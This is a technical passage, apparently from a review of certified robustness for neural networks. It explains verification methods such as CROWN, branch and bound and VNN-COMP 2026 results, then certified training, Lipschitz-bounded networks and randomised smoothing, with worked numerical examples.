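The bound is −0.5, no better than intervals, whether both neurons use slope 0, both use slope 1, or one uses each. A common rule is to use slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, because this leaves less space between the lines. Here u and −l are both 2, so the two slopes leave equal space, and the proof fails with either.

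With slope 0.5, the x1 terms cancel too. The bound is then +0.5, exactly the true minimum, which proves the network robust.

A later version, α-CROWN, finds such slopes automatically by gradient ascent, adjusting each slope in the direction that raises the bound. Starting from 0 in the example, every increase of 0.1 in both slopes raises the bound by 0.2, and setting both to any value between 0.25 and 0.75 is enough for a proof. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so stopping the search early can make the bound weaker but never wrong. A GPU can adjust the slopes for many neurons and pictures at once.

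Other verifiers push shapes called zonotopes forward through the network while recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. The standard zonotope for a ReLU gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That slope is 0.5 for h1 and h2, so this method proves the example without search.

### What relaxing one neuron at a time cannot prove

The upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 form a triangle around the graph of a ReLU. Letting the switch d in the mixed-integer formulation take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. Minimising the margin over all the triangles together is then a linear program.

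The triangle is the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of a single ReLU between l and u. Any convex region that contains the graph must contain its two ends and its kink, and therefore the triangle between them. A method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region therefore can't give tighter bounds than the linear program over triangles with the same l and u. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

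The worked example does not run into the barrier, but a small change makes it do so. Reverse the signs of the three neurons and change the constant:

flipped margin = h3 − h1 − h2 + 0.5.

The flipped margin equals 1.5 minus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so its minimum is also 0.5 and the network is again robust. But at the input (0, 0), the triangles allow h1 and h2 to be 1 when both are really 0, so the bound there is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. No choice of slopes can fix this, so a proof has to account for how h1 and h2 depend on each other.

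A cutting plane does this with an extra inequality that holds for the real network but not for the triangles. Here, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 is true for every input in the set and rules out h1 = h2 = 1 at (0, 0). Adding it raises the bound on the flipped margin to 0.5. Useful inequalities are hard to find in a large network. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that extends α-CROWN, can derive them from cases it has already ruled out.

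### Semidefinite and second-order cone relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link neurons through products of variables. A ReLU with input z and output h always satisfies h² = hz, because h is either 0 or z. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables, such as h1² or h1·x1, with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables stays nonnegative when written in the new variables.

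This is enough to prove the flipped margin positive. Adding the equations for h1 and h2 and rearranging gives

(h1 + h2 − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2 and neither square can be negative, so h1 + h2 − x1 is at most √2, or about 1.414. The flipped margin is 1.5 minus that quantity, so it is at least 0.086. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can achieve a positive bound here.

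The computation required rises steeply with network size, because a network with 1,000 neurons already needs a matrix of about a million entries. Second-order cone relaxations require less computation, as they keep only selected conditions on squares instead of a condition on the whole matrix. In the example, conditions on the two squares above would give the same bound of 0.086, but a verifier would need a way to select those squares. None of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition has semidefinite relaxations among its listed methods.

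### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers get past the barrier mainly by splitting the problem into cases. They first compute a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not positive, they choose an undecided ReLU and separately bound the case where it is active and the case where it is inactive. They discard any case whose bound is positive and continue splitting the rest. This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete if the verifier solves the final cases exactly, because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state.

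In the worked example, splitting on the signs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 gives four cases:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin | What the signs imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 0.5 + x1 | x1 is at least 0 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | 0.5 + x2 | x2 is at least 0 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 0.5 − x2 | x2 is at most 0 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0.5 − x1 | x1 is at most 0 |

The margin is at least 0.5 in every case, so the network is robust. The same four cases prove the flipped margin positive.

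The information in the last column is essential. Over the original square, 0.5 + x1 can be as low as −0.5, so a verifier that fixed the states of the ReLUs but forgot the conditions behind them would still fail. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, builds these conditions into the bound. In the first case, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least zero, so subtracting half of each can only lower the expression:

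0.5 + x1 − 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) = 0.5.

The verifier finds the multipliers (here 0.5 and 0.5) by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes. It can therefore process many cases on a GPU without calling a linear-programming solver for each.

When a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu with its five, several verifiers can also split the perturbation set into smaller boxes. An image with thousands of pixels has too many dimensions to split this way, so splitting on ReLUs usually works better.

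The developers of α,β-CROWN added a step called Clip-and-Verify in 2025. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it removes parts of a case that are already proved safe and tightens the limits on neurons in the rest. In the example, slope 0 gives a bound of 0.5 − x1 on the margin, which is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x1 of at least 0.5. Within that smaller box, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −0.5 to 2, so the common rule now selects slope 1. The new bound is 0.5 + x1, which is at least 1, so the proof is complete without splitting on any ReLU. The developers report that, on one family of control problems, the technique can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half.

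The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the network's size. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen use this in ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, one can replace h3, which is always active, with 1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1). The output is the same for every input in the set, but there are now two more undecided ReLUs, and the best bound from triangles falls from 0.5 to 0. The proof then fails because it must show that the margin is above zero. How easily a verifier can certify a network therefore depends partly on how its developers wrote the function down.

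### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best verifier on each benchmark then gets 100 points, and the others' scores are scaled relative to it. In 2026 the main track had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. In 2025 there were 7 ranked verifiers and 16 benchmarks, so the maximum was 1,600.

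| Verifier | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Problems solved in 2026 (of 3,373) | Place in 2025 | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | new | |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 4 | 987.2 |

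NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth in 2026, but would have come third without penalties for wrong answers. The most surprising entry was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came within 3% of the winner's score by combining known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound solver. In both years the organisers concluded that the best verifiers combine linear bounds computed on GPUs with branch and bound.

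Comparing the entries SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what branching adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting any cases. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison is not entirely fair because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN can solve alone. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so branching made almost no difference there.

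Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, as the winner's results on six benchmarks show. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Benchmark | Network | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
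| VGG16 photographs | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks trained for certification | convolutional image classifiers | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly limited to +1 or −1 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The largest network, VGG16, was among the easiest to verify. Some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves few ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size. These networks use a function that jumps from −1 to +1 where others use a ReLU, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can reverse its output.

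None of these figures is a certified accuracy. The designers of the two photograph benchmarks with 100-second limits removed pictures that CROWN could certify easily, and the set of networks trained for certification deliberately includes hard cases. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed that set, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 unselected test pictures for each of its six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It reached no answer for 5% of the pictures overall and 14.3% for the worst network, where the 1,433 unfinished attempts took more than 16 days of computing time.

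## Training networks so that they can be certified

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the developer trained the network. Le and Cao trained their MNIST networks in the ordinary way, and the verifier certified only 22.3% of the pictures at an l-infinity radius of 0.008. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) trained an MNIST network with interval bounds in its objective. It reached 94.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3, almost 40 times as large, and its ordinary accuracy was 98.5%, about one point below Le and Cao's networks. Training for certification reduces ordinary accuracy far more on colour photographs.

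### Why ordinary networks certify poorly

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how easy they are to certify. The three-neuron example in the previous section had a true minimum margin of 0.5, but interval arithmetic gave a bound of −0.5. Its margin equals 0.5 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, and another ReLU network computes the same thing:

a = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), b = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2),

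margin = 0.5 + a + ReLU(b − a).

Here a is |x1| and b is |x2|. Neither a nor the last ReLU can be negative, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is exact. Ordinary training doesn't favour either network, because their outputs are identical, but training that includes the interval bound favours the second.

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose every neuron adds up 100 inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If each input can vary by 0.01 in either direction, interval arithmetic allows the sum to vary by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times as much. A ReLU halves the width of an interval centred on zero, so each layer widens the intervals about fivefold, and six layers widen them more than 15,000-fold. The real outputs usually vary much less, because a single change to the picture cannot push every neuron to its limit at once.

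Adversarial training can produce networks that resist attacks but are still hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, or two grey levels. It classified 88.2% of the test pictures correctly and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A verifier with up to ten minutes per picture certified the network's robustness on 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, a similar network kept 41.6% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of the 500. The networks may be robust on many of the uncertified pictures, but the verifier did not prove it.

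### The certified loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy. With two classes, and with m as the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, it is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

which is about 0.05 when m is 3, 0.69 when m is 0 and 3.05 when m is −3.

To make a network robust, one would like to minimise the worst loss within the radius. The objective is then to find weights that minimise

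the average over training examples (x, y) of max L(f(x′), y),

where the maximum covers all x′ within ε of x. Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would need it millions of times. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound instead, which it gets by putting a lower bound on the margin into the loss. Since the loss falls as the margin rises,

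loss at the attacked input ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

In the three-neuron example, the lowest margin is 0.5, so the true worst-case loss is about 0.474. The interval bound on the margin is −0.5, which gives a certified loss of 0.974. Training can reduce the certified loss by raising the true margin or by changing the weights so that the intervals become narrower. Once the interval bound is above zero, the network is certified at that training picture.

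Early in training, the intervals are so wide that the certified loss provides little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with interval bounds in 2019, therefore began with a radius of zero and raised it gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). During this ramp-up they also moved from the ordinary loss to the certified one by minimising

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

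while lowering κ from 1 to 0. Shi and colleagues shortened the process in 2021 by starting from weights that keep the intervals narrow. De Palma's schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has one epoch of ordinary training and 80 of ramp-up out of 160 in total.

These details matter more than researchers had assumed. Kaulen and colleagues found that gradually changing κ, which later work had stopped doing, was crucial. With κ and the other settings tuned together, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, reached 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 59.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% in its original publication.

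### Why looser bounds can train better networks

The loosest bounds have often produced the networks with the highest certified accuracy, although one would expect tighter bounds to give a better training signal because they are closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues traced this to two other properties of the bounds, which are whether a bound changes continuously as the weights change and how sensitive it is to those changes.

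CROWN's common rule for the lower line of a ReLU (slope 1 if u is larger than −l, otherwise slope 0) can make the bound jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from l = −1 to u = 0.99. The slope is 0, so the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. If a slight change in a weight raises u to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to −1. Gradient descent relies on the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect this jump. The interval bound is 0 in both cases, and it always changes continuously with the weights.

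De Palma also attributes the success of loose bounds to their smoothness and continuity. If that is right, smoothing the loss should make it possible to train with tight bounds, and Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that smoothing it with Gaussian noise does.

The paradox usually holds, but it has exceptions. CROWN-IBP bounds the output with CROWN's lines and the earlier layers with intervals, then shifts towards plain intervals during the ramp-up. In Kaulen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 60.9%, against 56.0% for training with intervals alone. At 8/255, plain intervals did slightly better, at 35.4% against 34.4%.

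### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Better training cannot remove every weakness of interval arithmetic. Take a network with one input x and the score

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 4),

which labels x "high" if s is above 1 and "low" otherwise. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2 and returns to 0 at x = 4. The labels at these three points are low, high and low, and each is robust at any radius below 1.

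At x = 2 and radius r, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of (2 − r) − 2r = 2 − 3r, which is above 1 only if r is less than 1/3. At x = 4, the upper bound on the score is 4r, so the proof fails when r is 1/4 or more. Extending the same zigzag to more points shrinks the provable radius further.

Other weights might do better on these three points, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that the problem is general for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points spaced 2 apart for which interval arithmetic cannot prove that any such network classifies them all robustly. They also proved that for any network of any depth that classifies three points, interval arithmetic cannot prove some valid robustness requirement on those points.

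An earlier theorem by the same researchers is more encouraging. For any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and has interval bounds almost as tight as the function's true range. The two theorems are compatible because in the earlier one the designer chooses a network to suit the function, while in the impossibility result for three points the network is given first and a requirement is then chosen so that the proof fails.

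These limits apply to interval proofs but not to verifiers that use branch and bound, which is one reason to train with intervals and then verify with a stronger method.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Training on interval bounds alone makes a network easy to certify but greatly reduces its accuracy, because the network has to meet the robustness requirement even under very pessimistic bounds. Newer methods loosen this constraint by combining the certified loss with an adversarial attack.

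SABR, introduced by Müller and colleagues in 2023, runs an attack on each training image to find an adversarial input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that input instead of over the whole perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used a box with 1% of the full radius when that radius was 2/255 and 70% when it was 8/255.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, takes a weighted average:

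α × certified loss + (1 − α) × loss at the attacked input.

In the three-neuron example, α = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.974 + 0.5 × 0.474 = 0.724. De Palma set α to 0.5 at 8/255 but to only 0.004 at 2/255, so at the smaller radius a small weight on the certified loss is enough to make a network certifiable. A closely related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss.

The combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case. The certificates are still correct, because a separate sound verifier issues them after training, but the networks take more computation to verify. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with the published MTL-IBP settings for 2/255, CROWN alone certified 50.1% of the test pictures. The original publication reported 63.2% using branch and bound. A network trained with plain intervals reached 53.2% with CROWN alone, but its ordinary accuracy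 was 67.4%, compared with 80.0% for MTL-IBP. A system that has to certify each input within milliseconds may therefore certify more inputs with the older training method.

### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma's networks trained against attacks were accurate but almost impossible to certify, and he used them as teachers for certifiable ones. Teacher and student have the same architecture. In each network, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which the last layer takes as input. De Palma adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's. The penalty uses the same mixture of an attacked input and interval bounds as the rest of the loss, so it also discourages student features that could move far from the teacher's when the picture changes within the radius.

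On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not measurably change. On TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. A teacher trained without attacks gave worse results.

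The gains are small, but repeated runs make them credible. The large variation between seeds that Le and Cao found does not seem to affect networks trained for certification. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy were all less than one point either way, and Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of at most half a point over three seeds.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

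The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The first four rows are from Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned every method in the same way. Where they list two settings for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. CC-Dist is De Palma's method with a teacher. SortNet is designed to limit how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. De Palma quotes its figures from earlier work.

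| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, training methods that combine attacks and bounds are clearly better than those that use interval bounds alone. At 8/255, the methods based on bounds are within one percentage point of one another in certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

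Stronger verifiers would not help much at 8/255. The CC-Dist networks kept 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, so their true robust accuracy is between 35.1% and 36.4%. Only a better-trained network or a different design could raise it substantially. SortNet's lead of about five points suggests that design matters, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is about six points, so stronger verifiers could help more.

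These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test set. De Palma did so, as did Kaulen and colleagues, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on images held out from the training set, their results were always worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

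The methods above compute a new bound for every picture. Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change anywhere, which makes every certificate a matter of one division. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if, for all x and x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K × distance(x, x′).

Let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class. Moving from x to x′ can reduce g by at most K times the distance, so

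g(x′) ≥ g(x) − K × distance(x, x′).

If every such difference has constant K, then each starts at or above the margin, and none can reach zero within a distance smaller than

margin / K.

A margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 2 give a certified radius of 0.4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the theorem for general l-p norms, but most of these networks use l-2 distance.

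Researchers often build a network so that its vector of scores has Lipschitz constant 1 under the l-2 norm. The difference between two scores then has constant √2, because a change of length 1 in the scores affects the difference most when one score rises by 0.707 and the other falls by 0.707. With a margin of 0.8, the certified radius would be 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

The developer computes K once, before release. After that, certifying an input requires only running the network and dividing the margin by K. Mangal and colleagues consider this well suited to run-time checks, for which most other methods are too slow. An error in computing K would affect the certificate for every input.

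### Keeping the constant small

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers use an upper bound. If one layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by a factor of at most 2, together they can stretch them by a factor of at most 6. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network.

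This product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs of layers, the product exceeds one million while the true constant is still 1. A margin of 0.8 would then certify a radius of less than one millionth instead of 0.8.

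Orthogonal layers avoid this by using weight matrices W for which WᵀW is the identity. Such a matrix preserves all l-2 distances, as a rotation does, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and so is that of a product of any number of such matrices. ReLU can shrink vectors because it sets all negative values to zero, so designers instead use activation functions that preserve length, such as GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups.

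Orthogonal layers also make deep networks easier to train, because they preserve the length of the gradient as it travels back through the network. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, explain that a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot enlarge the gradient but may shrink it. If every layer shrank it by 10%, only about 1.5% would remain after 40 layers.

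It is difficult to keep the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. One solution is to use the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. This exponential is always orthogonal. For a two-by-two matrix with off-diagonal entries t and −t, for instance, the exponential is a rotation by the angle t, and training can change t freely. Singla and Feizi used this method for convolutions, the operations that scan an image for local patterns. Approximating the exponential takes several convolutions per layer, which makes training slow.

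On CIFAR-10, a network with 6 orthogonal layers reached 79.4% ordinary accuracy and 67.1% certified accuracy at an l-2 radius of 36/255. With 41 layers, the figures were 78.4% and 65.5%. The earlier version of the method had fallen to 71.3% and 55.7% at that depth. The improvements removed most of the harm from depth, but adding layers still did not improve accuracy.

Residual blocks, common in deep networks, pose another problem. They add a layer's output to its input, giving x + g(x). If g has constant 1, the simple bound for the block is 2, so each such block doubles the bound for the whole network. Mangal and colleagues describe a solution by Kai Hu and colleagues, who made g linear. The block is then x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix, and one can compute the constant of the single matrix I + W. If W multiplies everything by −0.5, the block halves all distances, so its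 constant is 0.5, while the simple bound is 1.5. This made non-trivial certification possible on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although linear blocks can express less than ordinary ones.

### Scaling up

Most Lipschitz-bounded networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones gained little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between 1 and 2 billion parameters and reports that accuracy continued to improve with size. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at an l-2 radius of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

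Much of the progress came from orthogonal layers that require less computation. At every training step, LipNeXt multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation instead of rebuilding it from a skew-symmetric matrix. The rotation is the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, so the first few terms of the exponential series, I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

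LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, provided the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to do the mixing. It doesn't use attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models, which has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

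These l-2 results are not directly comparable with the l-infinity results in the table. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and an l-2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one of them by 36 grey levels, or all of them by only 36/√3072, about 0.65 of a grey level each. Lipschitz-based training, which Mangal and colleagues described in 2023 as the clear leader in certified accuracy, does not lead at every l-infinity radius. The Lipschitz-based SortNet leads at 8/255 but is more than seven points behind the best methods at 2/255.

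### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They constructed a classification problem with labels +1 and −1, where each input has one reliable feature and many weak ones.

Suppose the reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time, and there are also 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, with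 or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this choice. If the reliable feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Mangal and colleagues reply that the two classes in this problem overlap, so the same input can occur with either label. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Adversarial examples are supposed to cause mistakes, but it is unclear what counts as a mistake when both labels are possible. They think it is more reasonable to assume, as in their theorem about test sets, that natural inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart.

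Under that assumption, a perfectly accurate, robust and easily certified classifier exists. It gives each class a score equal to minus the distance from x to the nearest natural input of that class. Moving x changes each score by at most the distance moved, so the difference between two scores has Lipschitz constant K = 2. At a natural input, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of −2ε or less, so the margin is at least 2ε and margin/K is at least ε. The classifier is therefore right on every natural input and certifiably robust there at every radius below ε.

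Mangal and colleagues cite a stronger result that Klas Leino proved in 2023. For any data separated in this way, some function has margin/K equal to the exact distance to the nearest change of label at every point, so the simple check misses no robust input. An incomplete verifier therefore does not always have to sacrifice accuracy or certifiable inputs.

Neither construction gives developers a way to train such a network. The distance-based classifier needs every natural input of every class, including pictures nobody has taken yet, but developers have only a training set. Leino points out that approximating his function with a piecewise linear network, such as one made of ReLUs, takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is robust but not certifiable. Even if the network has enough capacity, training may not find the right weights, because gradient descent can stop at a much worse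 solution. Mangal and colleagues accept these difficulties and argue only about what is possible in principle.

The measured gaps are still large. At 2/255, De Palma's certifiable CIFAR-10 networks had an average ordinary accuracy of 81.6%, while the teacher network trained against attacks reached 88.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 55.2% and 78.2%. If the classes are as well separated as Mangal and colleagues believe, then the overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' example can't explain this difference, and the training methods and the networks' limited capacity are more likely causes.

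The trend at 2/255 supports this explanation. In 2021, Shi and colleagues reported 66.8% ordinary accuracy and 52.9% certified accuracy. Both figures have since risen by more than 11 points, so the earlier networks had not reached an inherent limit. The results at 8/255 are less encouraging, because certified accuracy stayed at about 35% between Shi and colleagues' network and De Palma's, while ordinary accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.2%.

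Developers still have to trade accuracy for certifiability, and how much accuracy they give up depends on the radius and the settings. At a radius of 2/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks had 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, while another had slightly higher certified accuracy (64.4%) but lower ordinary accuracy (80.2%).

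## Guarantees from random noise

The certificates described so far depend on the network's weights, because a verifier has to bound each layer or a developer has to limit the Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing doesn't need access to the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the vote provably has the same winner at every nearby input.

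Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, but the radius they certified was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that the votes alone can support.

### The smoothing theorem

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. Let u be Gaussian noise, a list of independent random numbers, one for each number in the input, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

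g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + u) = c.

Write pA for the probability of the top class and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every input within l-2 distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, such a number is below 2.326 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

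Suppose σ is 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99. The other classes then share at most 0.01, so Φ⁻¹(pB) is at most −2.326, and

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

An l-2 distance of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel value, or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixel values. Setting pB to 1 − pA, as here, simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however large, and for a linear one it gives the exact robust distance. For example, the toy classifier from the first section adds up three pixels. Its example picture has a margin of 0.25, so it is robust up to an l-2 distance of about 0.144. With σ = 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.173, so pA is Φ(0.25/0.173) = Φ(1.44). The theorem then gives R = 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.144.

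### The worst base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. We know that f returns A with probability pA when the noise is centred on x, and we want the lowest probability with which f could return A when the noise is centred on x + δ.

To make that probability as low as possible, f should return B at the points whose likelihood grows by the largest factor after the move. The ratio of a point's new likelihood to its old one depends only on how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on telling two distributions apart, the worst f therefore returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B on the other. The boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from x to give A the right probability before the move.

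After a move of length |δ|, this worst classifier returns A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ),

which is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). In the example, a move of 1 leaves A with at least Φ(2.326 − 2) = 63% of the votes. A move of 1.2 could leave it with only 47%.

Nobody can certify an l-2 radius larger than R from the vote shares alone, because the worst classifier is consistent with the same shares. A real network may be robust well beyond R, but proving it would require other information about the network.

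Later work proved the same theorem using Lipschitz constants. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The difference between these values for two classes therefore has Lipschitz constant 2/σ, and dividing the margin by this constant gives R. Smoothing can thus be seen as giving any network a known Lipschitz bound.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

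1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the class with the most votes.
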